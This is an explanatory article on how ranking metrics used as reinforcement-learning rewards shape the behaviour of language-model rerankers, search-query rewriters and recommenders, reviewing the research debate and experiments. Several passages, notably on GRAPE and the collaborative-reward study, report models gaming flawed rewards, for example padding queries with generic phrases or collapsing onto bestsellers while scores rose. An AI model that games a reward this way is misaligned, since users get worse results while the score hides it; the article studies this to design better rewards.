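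Chen and Karger tested this with three versions of a search program, all built on the same simple statistical model of relevance. The first ranked documents by their probability of relevance. The second was designed to get at least one relevant document into the top ten. It filled each position as if all the documents above it were irrelevant, which led it to favour documents unlike them. The third was designed to make all ten documents relevant, so it filled each position as if those above it were relevant and favoured similar ones. They ran all three on 249 topics from TREC, a long-running series of tests for search systems.

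| Aim of the program | Topics with at least one relevant document in the top ten | Topics with ten | Precision@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sort by probability | 79.1% | 2.0% | 0.333 |
| At least one relevant document | 83.5% | 0.4% | 0.269 |
| Ten relevant documents | 67.1% | 8.4% | 0.337 |

Each specialised program beat the sorted list on its own goal by a statistically significant margin but did worse than the list on the other program's goal. The program that aimed for one relevant document succeeded on about 11 more topics than sorting did, but its precision fell by a fifth. Its reciprocal rank rose only from 0.563 to 0.579, which could be due to chance.

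Variety also helped when people disagreed about what was relevant. Averaged over 50 topics that two people had labelled separately, 1.62 of the two people got at least one document they considered relevant from the variety-seeking program, compared with 1.28 from the sorted list.

If exactly one item can be correct, assuming the earlier items are wrong raises the probability of each remaining item by the same factor, so their order doesn't change. The variety-seeking program would therefore sort by probability, as it would in the gene task.

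Average precision can even favour putting the less likely meaning first. Suppose there are ten malware pages and only one page about the myth, with the same 70/30 split. Putting the myth page first gives an expected average precision of 0.859, whereas putting it last gives 0.727. Average precision divides by the number of relevant documents, so the only relevant page for a reader interested in the myth counts for ten times as much as each of the ten relevant pages for a reader interested in malware. This result agrees with Chen and Karger's conclusion that sorting by probability is not optimal for average precision.

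"Less is More" recommends that a system directly maximise the expected value of whatever metric matters, which it calls the Expected Metric Principle. To the criticism that this "teaches to the test", it replies that gaming happens when the test fails to measure what people want from the system. Optimising for at least one relevant document lowers precision, but the paper dismisses this loss because precision is the wrong metric for someone who needs only one document. That reasoning is sound for that person, but a researcher collecting every trial of a drug would get a worse system from the same optimisation, and the higher score would not show this.

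### The missing cost of long lists

Adding another item to the end of a list can't lower its hit@1, reciprocal rank, recall@k, average precision or NDCG, as long as the ideal list for NDCG doesn't depend on what the model included. Even precision@k can't fall when k is fixed, because an empty place and a wrong item both count as zero. OpenAI's gene score can't fall either. Training on any of these scores therefore doesn't reward a model for stopping while the next item might be correct and still count.

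This is harmless if a reader can ignore the extra items. It matters if someone has to act on each of them. Suppose a laboratory will test every gene on the list, and each test costs 8% of the value of finding the right one. The reward could then be 1 for including the correct gene, minus 0.08 for each gene listed. With five candidates whose probabilities are 50%, 20%, 10%, 5% and 2%, the expected rewards are:

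| Genes listed | Chance of including the correct one | Cost of tests | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.08 | 0.42 |
| 3 | 80% | 0.24 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 87% | 0.40 | 0.47 |

The best list has three genes, because the fourth adds only a 5% chance of success, which is less than the 8% penalty for including it. Under Recall@5, the best list would have had all five.

The right length changes again if the laboratory tests the genes one at a time and stops when it finds the cause. It then runs the fifth test only if the first four have failed, which raises the fifth gene's chance from 2% to about 13%. That is more than the 8% cost of the test, so all five genes belong on the list. A practitioner who wants to penalize length therefore has to know how people will use the list, because a penalty copied from another task could easily make the model stop too early.

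### Which queries improve

A model can't always improve on every query at once, because its parameters and training steps are limited and a change that helps with one kind of query may hurt another. When queries conflict in this way, the metric determines which ones matter more.

Suppose training could either move the correct answer from second place to first on one group of queries, or bring a missing correct answer into fifth place on another group of the same size. Hit@1 rises by 1 per query for the first improvement and by 0 for the second. Reciprocal rank rises by 0.5 and 0.2, so it also favours improving lists that were already good. Recall@5 rises by 0 and 1, so it favours adding the missing answers. NDCG rises by 0.37 and 0.39, so it rewards the two improvements almost equally.

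The effect may not appear in practice, because better medical knowledge might well improve both groups together, and all four metrics would then rise. The calculation only shows which group each metric would favour if the model could not improve both.

### Whether the scores can be averaged

All of these comparisons average a score over several outcomes, and some researchers reject averaging reciprocal ranks. *Some Common Mistakes in IR Evaluation, and How They Can Be Avoided* (Fuhr, 2017) gives "Thou shalt not compute MRR" as its first commandment. In Fuhr's example, one system puts the first relevant document at positions 1, 2 and 4 for three queries, and another puts it at position 2 every time. The first system has the better mean reciprocal rank (0.58 against 0.5) but the worse mean position (2.33 against 2).

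Fuhr's deeper objection is that reciprocal rank falls by 0.5 between positions 1 and 2, and by the same amount between position 2 and finding nothing relevant. He concludes that the score is only an *ordinal scale*, which shows whether one result is better than another but not by how much. Averages need at least an *interval scale*, such as temperature in Celsius, where equal differences in the numbers represent equal differences in what is measured. Fuhr would average the positions instead.

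In a 2020 reply quoted in Moffat's *Batch Evaluation Metrics in Information Retrieval* (2022), Sakai questioned the claim that those two gaps could never match users' own sense of usefulness. Moffat develops the point by imagining a search company whose market research finds that users would pay 1 cent for a list with a relevant document in first place, half a cent if it is second, a third of a cent if it is third, and so on. These prices equal the reciprocal rank, and nobody would object to the company averaging its income per query. Moffat argues that any metric can be averaged if there is an outside reason to think that its values reflect usefulness.

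In *Response to Moffat's Comment on "Towards Meaningful Statements in IR Evaluation"*, Ferrante, Ferro and Fuhr (2022) argue that a good reason for a metric's numbers is not enough to make it an interval scale, because the formal theory of measurement includes equal spacing between possible values among the axioms that define one. Reciprocal rank does not meet this axiom, since it has no possible value between 0.5 and 1. Some metrics do qualify. In *A General Theory of IR Evaluation Measures*, Ferrante, Ferro and Pontarollo (2018) found that precision and recall are always interval scales when applied to a set of results.

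Ferrante, Ferro and Fuhr want conclusions that hold under any permissible change of scale. For example, Paris is colder than Rome on average in both Celsius and Fahrenheit. But if only the order of the scores is meaningful, any change that keeps that order is permissible, and such a change can reverse which of two averages is higher. This happens to X and Y when reciprocal rank is replaced by its square root.

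Moffat (2023), in *Categorical, Ratio, and Professorial Data*, replies with the example of a payroll. Eight professors earn $700, $750, $850 or $1,000 a week according to grade, and their average salary is $812.50. The salary levels are unevenly spaced, yet the average is plainly a real quantity. Moffat reports asking Ferro about this case, and Ferro held that the average is not appropriate once we know there are no other salary levels. By then, the organisers of a 2023 European conference had circulated peer-review guidelines that questioned averaging reciprocal rank.

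When a score is used as a reward, Moffat's argument about gaps between possible values is the stronger one. X can score higher than Y on average whether or not some other list could have scored 0.75, and training has to average scores anyway. But Moffat's case for averaging holds only if the values are justified. The salaries in Moffat's example are amounts that a university actually pays, while the market research behind the reciprocal-rank prices is invented. Someone who trains on reciprocal rank therefore needs a reason to believe that a guaranteed second place is worth no more than an even chance of first.

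If the spacing is arbitrary, as Fuhr's side argues, training will still act on it, and part of the resulting behaviour will be arbitrary too. Their remedies still require a choice, however. Training a model to minimise the position itself, for example, requires deciding what position to assign to a missing answer. If a missing answer counts as position 11, X has a mean position of 6 and loses to Y, which has a mean of 3. X would win only if a missing answer counted as less than 5.

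The other remedy, which Ferrante, Ferro and Fuhr call intervalisation, takes every value the metric can have and spaces those values equally. They say this preserves the metric's assumptions about users as far as possible, because the ranked lists stay in the same order. For reciprocal rank with a cutoff of 10, first place still scores 1, but second place scores 0.9 and third 0.8. Moffat objects that this makes a drop from position 1 to 2 no more important than a one-place drop much further down, which few users would accept.

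The cutoff, which may have been chosen only to limit the length of the list, would also determine whether a model learned to gamble on first place. With a cutoff of 10, Y gets an equally spaced score of 0.8 and X gets 0.5, although X scores higher on ordinary reciprocal rank. With a cutoff of 4, the two methods tie on the equally spaced score, and with a cutoff of 3, X scores higher.

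## What happened when models were trained on different ranking scores

Calculations can show which lists a metric favours, but not how far training moves a real model towards them. The best evidence of this effect comes from the few experiments that train the same model on the same data with different rewards. In most of them, switching from one position-based score to another made little difference, while a reward that ignored an item's position among its competitors could leave the model worse at ranking than before training.

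### Credit for first place only, or for lower places too

*Recreating OpenAI’s reinforcement fine-tuning demo with Llama models*, the open replication of OpenAI's gene task, compared hit@1 with 1/rank directly. Its data came from genome-wide association studies, which look for stretches of DNA that differ between people with and without a disease. Such a stretch can contain several genes, and the model had to rank them by their relevance to the disease. Unlike in OpenAI's version, the prompt listed the candidates, so the correct gene was always among them. The replication used Llama 3.1 8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, and had about 600 training examples and 270 test examples. No causal gene appeared in both sets.

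The model put the correct gene first in 50% of test cases after training on 1/rank and in 48% after training on hit@1. The gap is about five cases, which could easily be chance. The model trained on 1/rank did better further down the list, with a statistically significant lead for the top five and larger cutoffs. This fits the incentives, since hit@1 did not penalize the model for leaving out genes after the first.

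The tie in first place is also easy to explain, because the rewards differ only for lists that don't have the correct gene first. During training on 1/rank, the average reward rose from about 0.35 to nearly 0.8, and the curve for hit@1 was only slightly lower. By the end, most training lists had the correct gene first, so they got the same score under every reward.

Training raised the model's accuracy by 26 points, from 24%, but more than half of that gain may have come from finishing the answer rather than from ranking genes better. In 36% of cases, the untrained model reasoned for so long that it ran out of tokens before writing a list. When it did write one, it was right about 38% of the time. Asking it to reason in 200 words or less almost eliminated the problem and raised its accuracy to 38% without any training.

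With the shorter prompt, accuracy fell from 48% to 38% for the model trained on hit@1, which made it no better than the untrained model with the same prompt. The model trained on 1/rank was unaffected. It may have learned a more robust skill because 1/rank gives partial credit. But the comparison used only one training run per reward, and two runs with the same reward might have differed as much.

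The first experiments used models with 3 billion parameters, which needed extra rewards for correct formatting and a penalty for unnecessary text in the gene list. Llama 3.2 3B soon learned to name only one gene. Under 1/rank alone, adding a second gene can raise the score but not lower it. With the penalty, each addition could also lose points, and a one-word answer avoided that risk.

Rewarding a model only for its top choice can still produce a good full ranking if a program builds the list from repeated choices. In *Rank-R1*, Zhuang, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained models to pick the most relevant of 20 documents. A correct pick in the right format earned 1 and anything else earned 0. They chose this reward because it is easy to check and their training data usually had only one judged document per query. A sorting program ranks 100 search results by repeatedly having the model pick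 the best document in a group, so the whole order depends on how well the model picks. On two sets of web-search queries from TREC, training raised the NDCG@10 of a 7-billion-parameter model from 0.694 to 0.739 and from 0.654 to 0.691. The gene model, by contrast, wrote its whole list at once, and hit@1 scored only the first gene.

Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CONFIT v3*, compared rewarding a single pick with rewarding a full ordering. They trained Qwen3-8B to match résumés to job posts, using groups of four résumés of which the employer had accepted one. One version named the best résumé and received a reward of 1 or 0. The other ranked all four and received a reward based on NDCG. On 200 test tasks with 20 résumés each, NDCG@10 (on a scale of 0 to 100) was 47.5 before training, 52.4 after training on single picks and 55.0 after training on full orderings.

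This comparison changes the task as well as the score. Only one version was trained to write a full ranking, which is what the system does in use, and Yu and colleagues attribute its lead to this. The result therefore doesn't show how much NDCG contributed.

The gap also changes elsewhere in the paper, where the same two methods score 52.1 and 52.4 with the same number of training examples. The paper doesn't explain the change, but the untrained model scores 49.0 there instead of 47.5, so the test conditions probably differed. One possible difference is the number of passes the model made through the list. In a separate test, a second pass raised NDCG@10 from 55.4 to 58.0.

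Cleaner labels helped about as much as the better reward. Yu and colleagues removed every training example on which the untrained model had put the accepted résumé first in fewer than two of five attempts. Only 4,300 of the 11,700 examples remained, but NDCG@10 rose from 55.0 to 58.0. Many of the removed examples contained résumés that looked stronger than the accepted one, probably because those people had never applied for the job. With such labels, any of these formulas would penalize a sensible ranking. However, removing only half of the hard examples lowered the score to 53.4, which is hard to explain if removing all of them helps. Gaps of two or three points in these experiments may therefore be partly noise.

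*Reasoning Reranking with Semantic IDs as the Sole Item Representation* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is a newer comparison that also favours partial credit. The models were trained to rank 30 short videos for a user, with each video shown only as a short code. An 8-billion-parameter model trained with a graded ranking reward did better than one rewarded for first place alone when both were tested on the same 400 users. The main measure was NDCG@5, which gives credit down to fifth place, so the gene replication would lead us to expect an advantage for the graded reward.

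### Different formulas for the same position

When lower places do earn credit, the exact amount seems to matter less. Li, Belligundu and colleagues (2026), in *RRCM*, built a recommender in which Qwen3-1.7B names one item and a program ranks the whole catalogue by how similar each title is to that name. The reward depends on the position of the item the user actually chose next. In one experiment, on Amazon data about CDs and vinyl records, they compared a stepped reward with one shaped like NDCG:

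| Position of the correct item | Stepped reward | NDCG-shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 1 |
| 2nd | 0.8 | 0.63 |
| 5th | 0.8 | 0.39 |
| 10th | 0.5 | 0.29 |

Both rewards also gave a little credit when the correct item was lower in the ranking. Over eight runs, the NDCG-shaped reward raised the share of cases with the correct item in the top five by an average of 0.0010, and in the top ten by 0.0011. NDCG itself changed by at most 0.0001.

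Predicting someone's next album from an entire catalogue is very hard. The main version of the system had the right one in its top five in only 0.96% of cases, so an improvement of 0.001 could be about a tenth of the total. But it amounts to only one case in a test set of 1,000. The NDCG-shaped version also penalized badly formatted and overlong outputs, so the formula may not be responsible even for this improvement.

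In *ERANK*, Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared reciprocal rank with NDCG for document search. Their model, based on Qwen3-4B, reads one document at a time and gives it a relevance score from 0 to 10, and a program sorts the documents by score. They first trained the model to imitate a larger one, QwQ-32B, and then applied reinforcement learning with 2,048 queries and 20 documents for each. The model scored each document five times, and the program sorted all 100 scores for a query together.

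One reward for a relevant document's score was 1 divided by its position in that order. The other was its share of the NDCG. Both rewards penalized an irrelevant document's score if it came above a relevant one. If it came below all the relevant ones, the reward was close to 1 for staying near the score the model would have given before reinforcement learning. Cai and colleagues also tried a reward for matching the score given by QwQ-32B, the "teacher", which did not depend on position.

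| Reward | Average | BRIGHT | FollowIR | BEIR-5 | TREC DL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 32.8 | 22.0 | 11.2 | 30.0 | 68.1 |
| Reciprocal rank | 33.8 | 22.7 | 11.0 | 32.4 | 68.9 |
| NDCG | 33.8 | 21.5 | 13.2 | 32.8 | 67.6 |
| Matching the teacher's scores | 31.1 | 22.3 | 8.7 | 30.8 | 62.6 |

BRIGHT contains queries that require reasoning, FollowIR tests whether a model follows instructions about what counts as relevant, BEIR-5 combines five collections, and TREC DL consists of ordinary web searches. FollowIR uses its own metric, and the other three use NDCG@10.

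The models trained on reciprocal rank and on NDCG had the same average score but did better on different benchmarks. Training on NDCG gave no clear advantage even on the three benchmarks scored with NDCG, where the NDCG-trained model beat the other only once, by 0.4 points. Its largest lead was 2.2 points on FollowIR, which isn't scored with NDCG, but without repeated runs it is impossible to tell whether that lead is real.

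The two rewards were also similar. In the training data, 19 of the 20 documents for each query were irrelevant, and the two formulas are identical for an irrelevant document ranked below the relevant one. The rewards could differ only on the relevant document and on irrelevant documents ranked above it.

### Rewards that ignore the other items

Matching the teacher's scores lowered the average by 1.7 points, and TREC DL fell by 5.5. The reward for each document was

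1 − (s − t)²/100

where s is the model's score and t is the teacher's. Suppose the teacher gives a relevant document 8 and an irrelevant one 7. A model that gives them 7 and 8 has them in the wrong order but earns 0.99 for each. A model that gives them 5 and 4 has them in the right order but earns only 0.91 for each. The reward favours the wrong order because it compares each score with the teacher's and never with the score of the other document.

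The teacher's quality only partly explains the decline. On TREC DL, the teacher, QwQ-32B, scored 66.1, while the smaller model scored 68.1 before reinforcement learning, so imitating the teacher could have lowered the smaller model's score. But that score fell to 62.6, below the teacher's. On FollowIR, the teacher scored higher than the smaller model, 14.1 to 11.2, and the smaller model still got worse.

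The comparison is confounded because the rewards also gave the model different information to learn from. The position-based rewards used labels marking which documents were relevant, while the matching reward used only the teacher's scores. The damage was also uneven, with slight gains on BRIGHT and BEIR-5.

*GRAPE* (Zhang, Zhuo and colleagues, 2026) provides a cleaner contrast because both of its rewards used the same target image. The study used CLIP, a model that turns text and images into vectors (lists of numbers) so that a program can find images by comparing their vectors with the query's. CLIP often does badly on queries unlike those it was trained on, such as ones in Chinese. The researchers left CLIP unchanged and trained a 3-billion-parameter language model to rewrite the queries in English.

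One reward was the similarity between the rewritten query and the target image. The other was the target's position among all the candidate images, scaled evenly from 1 for first place to −1 for last. On a collection of photographs with Chinese descriptions, average similarity rose throughout training with the similarity reward, but recall@1, the share of queries for which the target came first, fell steadily. The model had learned to add phrases such as "atmosphere and mood", which fit almost any photograph. With the position reward, recall@1 improved, reaching 58.0% for one version of CLIP, compared with 52.1% for rewrites by the untrained model.

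Zhang and colleagues explain the failure by splitting each image's vector z into two parts: μ, the average of all the images, and z̃, which is particular to that image. For a query vector q, the similarity is

q·z = q·μ + q·z̃

The term q·μ is the same for every image. A rewrite that raises it earns a higher reward although it brings the query closer to every image equally. Retrieval depends on the difference between the target's similarity and another image's:

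q·z(target) − q·z(other) = q·z̃(target) − q·z̃(other)

The shared term cancels, so raising it does nothing to move the target up.

Suppose one rewrite has a similarity of 0.30 to the target and 0.27 to the closest rival, while a vaguer one has a similarity of 0.36 to the target and 0.37 to the closest rival. The vaguer rewrite scores 0.06 higher on the similarity reward, but the first scores higher on the position reward because only it ranks the target at the top.

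Raising every image's score equally would not by itself change their order. Recall fell because the generic words also diluted the specific ones. CLIP's vectors all have the same length, so the more a query vector points towards the average image, the smaller the part of it that distinguishes one photograph from another.

The position reward gave second place almost as much as first (0.998 if there are 1,000 images). It still improved recall@1, which suggests that comparing the target with other images mattered more than how the reward spaced the positions. When the researchers checked 100 queries by hand, they also found that faulty rewrites fell from 14% to 3% after training. The faults included endlessly repeated hashtags and mixtures of Chinese and English.

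Other similarity rewards might fail in the same way. *Reinforced Preference Optimization for Recommendation* (2025) describes a reward based on how similar a recommended item is in meaning to the correct one. A model could consistently earn some of this reward by recommending a generic item that resembles many others, even if that item is never correct.

Adding even a small reward that ignores position to one that accounts for it can do harm. Li and colleagues added a bonus of at most 0.08 to their stepped reward. In one version, the model earned the bonus for searching for evidence, using it in the reasoning and not repeating phrases. The share of cases with the correct item in the top five fell by 0.63 percentage points, about two-thirds of the 0.96% that the main system achieved. By step 400 of training, the model had settled on a single answer.

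In another version, the researchers gave the bonus mainly for finding useful evidence and recommending items that appeared in it. The model recommended such items more often, by up to 9 percentage points, but the share of correct items in the top five fell by 0.0022.

The low cap on the bonus offered little protection because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in a group. If no output in a group comes near the correct item, the stepped reward gives them all 0. Only the bonus then differs between outputs, and the division scales up its small differences into advantages of normal size.

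### Small models, few runs and one right answer

The evidence that rewards that ignore position do harm is stronger than the evidence that any position-based score is better than another. In GRAPE, similarity and recall moved in opposite directions throughout training, which is hard to attribute to chance. The gaps between position-based scores are mostly a few points or less, and the gene replication, ERANK and ConFit v3 seem to have used one training run per reward. The models in these comparisons had between 1.7 and 8 billion parameters, so larger models might respond differently. Cai and Zhang's teams were each comparing a reward they had designed with an alternative, and may have put more work into their own.

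Most of the evaluations used NDCG, which puts a model trained on hit@1 at a disadvantage. For an application that shows only one result, the tie for first place in the gene replication is more relevant than the lead that graded rewards had in ConFit v3 and Tang and colleagues' study.

Each training example in these experiments had only one recorded correct item, which is the case where the metrics conflict least. The small differences between position-based scores are therefore roughly what the theory predicts, and they may not carry over to queries with several relevant items. None of these studies tested whether a model trained to find one relevant document writes more varied lists than one trained to find them all.

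## When the metric scores only part of the system

In most of these experiments, the ranked list was the final output, but in practice it is often one step in a longer process. A program may sort the list again, a language model may read it and write an answer, or a shop may show thousands of such lists to different customers. Training a model on a metric that scores every list correctly can still make the whole system worse.

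### Ranking in stages

Long lists are hard for a language model to rank all at once, so many systems rank them a piece at a time. In *ReasonRank*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained a model that sorts 100 passages in overlapping windows of 20. It ranks the bottom 20 first. The window then moves up ten places, so the best ten passages from the first window are ranked against the ten above them. The ninth window covers positions 1 to 20 and produces the final top ten. A passage that lands in the lower half of any window cannot move any higher, so a relevant passage that starts near the bottom has to reach the upper half nine times to make the top ten.

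Suppose a window contains two relevant passages, and the model places them either at positions 1 and 11 or at positions 9 and 10. With the usual NDCG weights, the sums are:

Positions 1 and 11: 1 + 0 = 1, because position 11 is beyond the cutoff

Positions 9 and 10: 0.301 + 0.289 = 0.590

Best possible (positions 1 and 2): 1 + 0.631 = 1.631

NDCG@10 is therefore 1/1.631 = 0.61 for positions 1 and 11, and 0.590/1.631 = 0.36 for positions 9 and 10.

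Yet only positions 9 and 10 carry both passages into the next window, where the model can move them up. If they are the only relevant passages among the 100, the final NDCG@10 can still reach 1. With positions 1 and 11, the system permanently loses the passage at position 11, and the final score can't exceed 0.61. In the last window, the ranking with the higher NDCG@10 is better because no later stage follows.

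As in the gene task, the choice of reward matters only when the model is unsure, because positions 1 and 2 are best for both the window and the final list.

Liu and colleagues added two terms to the reward:

NDCG@10 + φ × recall@10 + γ × RBO

RBO, or rank-biased overlap, measures how closely the model's order matches DeepSeek-R1's order for the same passages. Recall@10 is 0.5 when the two relevant passages are in positions 1 and 11, and 1 when they are in positions 9 and 10. Ignoring RBO, the reward is higher for the order that keeps both passages in the top 10 once φ is above about 0.5.

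They compared the rewards on BRIGHT, the benchmark of queries that require reasoning:

| Training of the 7-billion-parameter model | Average NDCG@10 |
|---|---|
| Imitating DeepSeek-R1's rankings | 33.15 |
| The same, then reinforcement learning on NDCG@10 alone | 34.20 |
| The same, then reinforcement learning on all three terms | 35.74 |

Reinforcement learning added 2.59 points with the full reward but only 1.05 with NDCG alone. The experiment removed recall and RBO together, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from carrying more passages forward. RBO might have helped for another reason, since it gives the model a full order to match instead of yes-or-no labels. The data mattered at least as much as the reward. Skipping a filter for inconsistent labels lowered the score by 1.54 points, the same amount as removing recall and RBO, and training only on ordinary web searches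 lowered it by 5.66.

Ranking all the passages in a single pass, without windows, would also remove the conflict, because NDCG@10 would then score the list that the user receives. Liu and colleagues point to earlier work in which language models ranked 100 or more passages this way, faster and more accurately than with a sliding window.

### Passages for a language model to read

Many search results now go to a language model instead of a person. In *retrieval-augmented generation*, a search program finds documents, a model called a reranker selects the best few, and an answering model writes a reply from them. The most relevant document may not be the most useful to the answering model. *Optimizing RAG Rerankers with LLM Feedback via Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the question "Who discovered penicillin?" A standard reranker might favour a long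 historical article, while the answering model might do better with a short timeline entry.

Irrelevant passages also matter more when the reader is a language model, because a person can skip one but a model may take a wrong answer from it. *Redefining Retrieval Evaluation in the Era of LLMs* (Trappolini, Cuconasu and colleagues, 2025) gave six models one relevant passage and four irrelevant ones, with instructions to decline if the passages did not contain the answer. It measured how distracting an irrelevant passage was by the probability that the model would try to answer from that passage alone. Qwen2.5-7B answered 87.8% of questions correctly with four weak distractors (below 20%) and 78.7% with four strong ones (above 80%). The other five models lost between 5 and 7 points. Standard ranking metrics can't detect this difference because they give every irrelevant passage a value of zero.

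A list that scores perfectly on those metrics can therefore still cause avoidable mistakes. Trappolini and colleagues compared two ways of selecting five of the top 25 search results for each question. Both put relevant passages first, but one filled the remaining places with the search program's highest-ranked passages and the other with the least distracting ones. Using the least distracting passages reduced a 70-billion-parameter Llama model's wrong answers from 9.5% to 3.0% and raised its correct answers from 78.4% to 80.2%. The model declined to answer the rest. Many of the avoided errors were probably on questions where none of the 25 results was relevant, so declining was the right response.

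The same researchers built a metric for this kind of reader. Each passage has a utility u, which is the probability that the model answers when it sees only that passage. Utility counts as positive for a relevant passage and negative for an irrelevant one. For k passages, the metric, called UDCG, is

UDCG = σ((sum of positive utilities)/k + γ × (sum of negative utilities)/k)

where σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and γ is usually 1/3. Suppose the relevant passage has a utility of 0.9. With four distractors at −0.1 each, the sum inside the brackets is 0.18 − 0.027 = 0.153, and UDCG is 0.54. With four at −0.9, the sum is 0.18 − 0.24 = −0.06, and UDCG is 0.49. NDCG would be the same for both lists.

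To test the metric, the researchers gave each model ten random sets of five passages per question and checked whether higher-scoring sets led to better answers. Over 30 combinations of model and dataset, the average correlation between score and answer quality was 0.54 for NDCG, 0.58 for plain precision and 0.64 for UDCG. Precision, which ignores order, did better than NDCG in all 30. UDCG did about as well with a learned weight for each position as without one. The position discount in NDCG suits a person reading down a page, but it therefore seems to have little value when a model reads five passages at once.

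The case for penalizing distractors is less settled. *Practical RAG Evaluation* (2025) proposes a metric without this penalty, on the grounds that distracting passages often do less harm to recent models. The metric instead measures how much of the most useful available evidence reaches the answering model. In Trappolini and colleagues' own tests, leaving out the negative utilities lowered UDCG's correlation by only about 4%. However, the 70-billion-parameter Llama lost about as much accuracy to strong distractors as the smaller models did, so greater size alone did not protect it.

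### Rewarding the final answer

Developers can reward the reranker according to the answer instead of designing a better metric for the passages. Wu and colleagues had a reranker select three or five passages from 100 search results, and Qwen2.5-7B answered from them. The reward had three parts: 1 if the reply exactly matched the reference answer, a score from 0 to 1 for the words the two shared (F1), and 1 if the reference answer appeared anywhere in the reply or −1 if it didn't. Training compared this reward with the reward for the original reranker's selection.

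The best reranker raised exact matches from 28.2% to 30.0% on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents, and from 35.5% to 36.6% on AmbigNQ, a set of questions with more precise wording. All four trained rerankers improved F1 on both sets, by 0.3 to 2.3 points. Each reranker was compared with its own performance before the new training, so practice on similar questions may explain part of the improvement. In Wu and colleagues' tests, the best reranker also helped answering models that were not used in its training, including GPT-4o, so its benefit was not limited to one model.

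*DynamicRAG* (Sun, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) let the reranker choose how many documents to pass on as well as which ones. The reward combined an exact match, two measures of similarity to the reference answer, a preference for short answers and a rating from another language model. For each question, the researchers sampled several selections and trained the model to prefer the one with the highest reward to the one with the lowest. Removing this stage lowered the average exact-match score across three datasets from 47.1% to 39.9%. In the main version, the same model selected the documents and wrote the answers, so some of the difference may have come from better writing.

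After training, the model usually passed along 12 to 14 documents, down from 14 or 15. Training on recall or NDCG would not have encouraged shorter lists, since neither score falls when a list gets longer. Sun and colleagues attribute the drop to the preference for brevity, but their formula uses the answer's length, not the number of documents. Another possible reason is that extra documents sometimes made the answers worse and so lowered the reward.

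Answer-based rewards also have gaps, because a model can give the right answer without using the passages. Qwen2.5-7B matched the reference answer on 17.8% of HotpotQA questions with no documents. On those questions, useless passages can earn as much reward as good ones, so the reranker learns little from the reward. Useless passages also wouldn't help a user check the answer against a source.

Conversely, the answering model can make poor use of a good search. *Agentic Conversational Search with Contextualized Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that Search-R1, a model trained to search and answer, did not answer better than its rivals even when its searches brought it closer to the answer. Such models still tend to rely on memory unless they are trained to use what they find. An answer-based reward would then give a good search too little credit.

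The rule for scoring the answer can also be faulty. Trappolini and colleagues tested eRAG, an earlier method that scores each passage by the answer a model writes from it alone. The five passages it selected included a relevant one for only 71% to 77% of questions, although the search results included one for 87%. They partly blame ROUGE-L, the word-overlap score that eRAG uses to compare answers. In their own tests, they required the model to decline to answer when the evidence was missing, and they counted an answer as correct only if at least one passage was relevant. This prevents the model from getting credit for answering from memory when the search fails, but it requires the relevance labels that answer-based rewards were meant to make unnecessary.

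These rewards also suit only some uses of search. A researcher collecting every trial of a drug needs the passages themselves, but a reward based on a short answer does not measure whether the search found all of them.

### One user and all users together

A recommender makes a separate list for each user, and the usual metrics score each list separately, then average the scores. Suppose 8% of users will choose a certain bestseller next. Putting it first for everyone gives a hit@1 of 8%. Putting a different product first for each user, each with an 8% chance of being right, also gives 8%. The score is therefore the same whether the shop promotes one product or thousands.

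In *What Gets Hacked in a Collaborative Reward for LLM Recommenders*, Li, Dong and colleagues (2026) found that reinforcement fine-tuning can push a model towards recommending the bestseller. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B to recommend products from users' past choices. The grader was SASRec, a conventional recommender that scores each product for each user. Such scores are attractive as rewards because they distinguish between products the user did not choose, while a right-or-wrong reward gives all of them zero.

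On a set of Amazon beauty products, the share of users whose actual next product was in their top ten (the hit rate) fell from 0.0851 to 0.0843. This difference of about 13 out of 15,750 test users was not statistically significant. But the number of different products ranked first for at least one user fell from 1,317 to 837.

The grader did not lack variety. When SASRec ranked the products directly, it put 3,407 different ones first. To find out what went wrong, the researchers split its score r for user u and item i into two parts:

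r(u, i) = m(i) + ε(u, i)

Here m(i) is item i's average score over many users, and ε(u, i) is the *personal remainder*, which is how much user u's score for the item differs from that average. The averages were estimated from 4,000 user histories, and the model was trained on each part separately.

| Reward | Hit rate | Different products in first place |
|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 0.0851 | 1,317 |
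| Full score | 0.0843 | 837 |
| Item average only | 0.0318 | 32 |
| Personal remainder only | 0.0813 | 1,830 |

Suppose product A has an average score of 6 and scores 6 for a particular user, while product B has an average of 4 but scores 5.5 for that user. A ranks first by full score, but B ranks first by the personal remainder (the user's score minus the product's average), because B scores 1.5 above its average for this user and A only matches its own.

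The item average is probably also easier to learn. It favours the same products for everyone, so an update for one user reinforces the updates for others. To learn the remainder, a small model must connect each user's history with particular products. This would explain how a grader with varied preferences can train a model with much narrower ones, although the experiments did not test this directly.

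GRPO's averaging doesn't solve the problem, because subtracting the mean reward of the 16 products sampled for one user preserves the differences between the products' averages. The correction instead subtracts each product's mean reward across many users. Increasing the KL penalty tenfold also had almost no effect, leaving 847 different products in first place.

The number of different products that came first fell from 1,830 with zero weight on the item average to 837 at normal weight and 358 at double weight. This is further evidence that the item average contributed to the collapse. Li and colleagues note that training on the parts separately doesn't show how much of the original collapse each part caused.

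Training on the remainder is also the correction they recommend. On the beauty products, it lowered the hit rate from 0.0843 to 0.0813, which means about 47 fewer users with a hit. Some loss is unsurprising, since product A in the example above may really be the more likely choice. A second version also divides the remainder by how much the product's score varies between users. It reached 1,915 different products with a hit rate of 0.0818.

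The loss of accuracy appeared in only one of the four settings, which combined two product categories with two ways of representing products as tokens. In the other three, both corrections had a higher hit rate than the full score. The largest improvement was on sports products, where the full score had cut the number of different first products from 840 to 169 and the hit rate from 0.0473 to 0.0418. The second correction raised them to 1,652 and 0.0464.

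Simpler rewards also did well. On the beauty products, subtracting a popularity penalty from the full score gave 1,377 different products and a hit rate of 0.0852. A reward based on whether the model named the correct product gave 1,659 and 0.0876, though with a higher learning rate. A team would therefore need a good reason to use another recommender's scores. Training on such scores can also reduce accuracy. In an earlier experiment, *Reinforced Preference Optimization for Recommendation* used SASRec's scores as the reward. The scores kept rising during training while accuracy fell, and the final NDCG@10 was 0.041, compared with 0.122 for a right-or-wrong reward.

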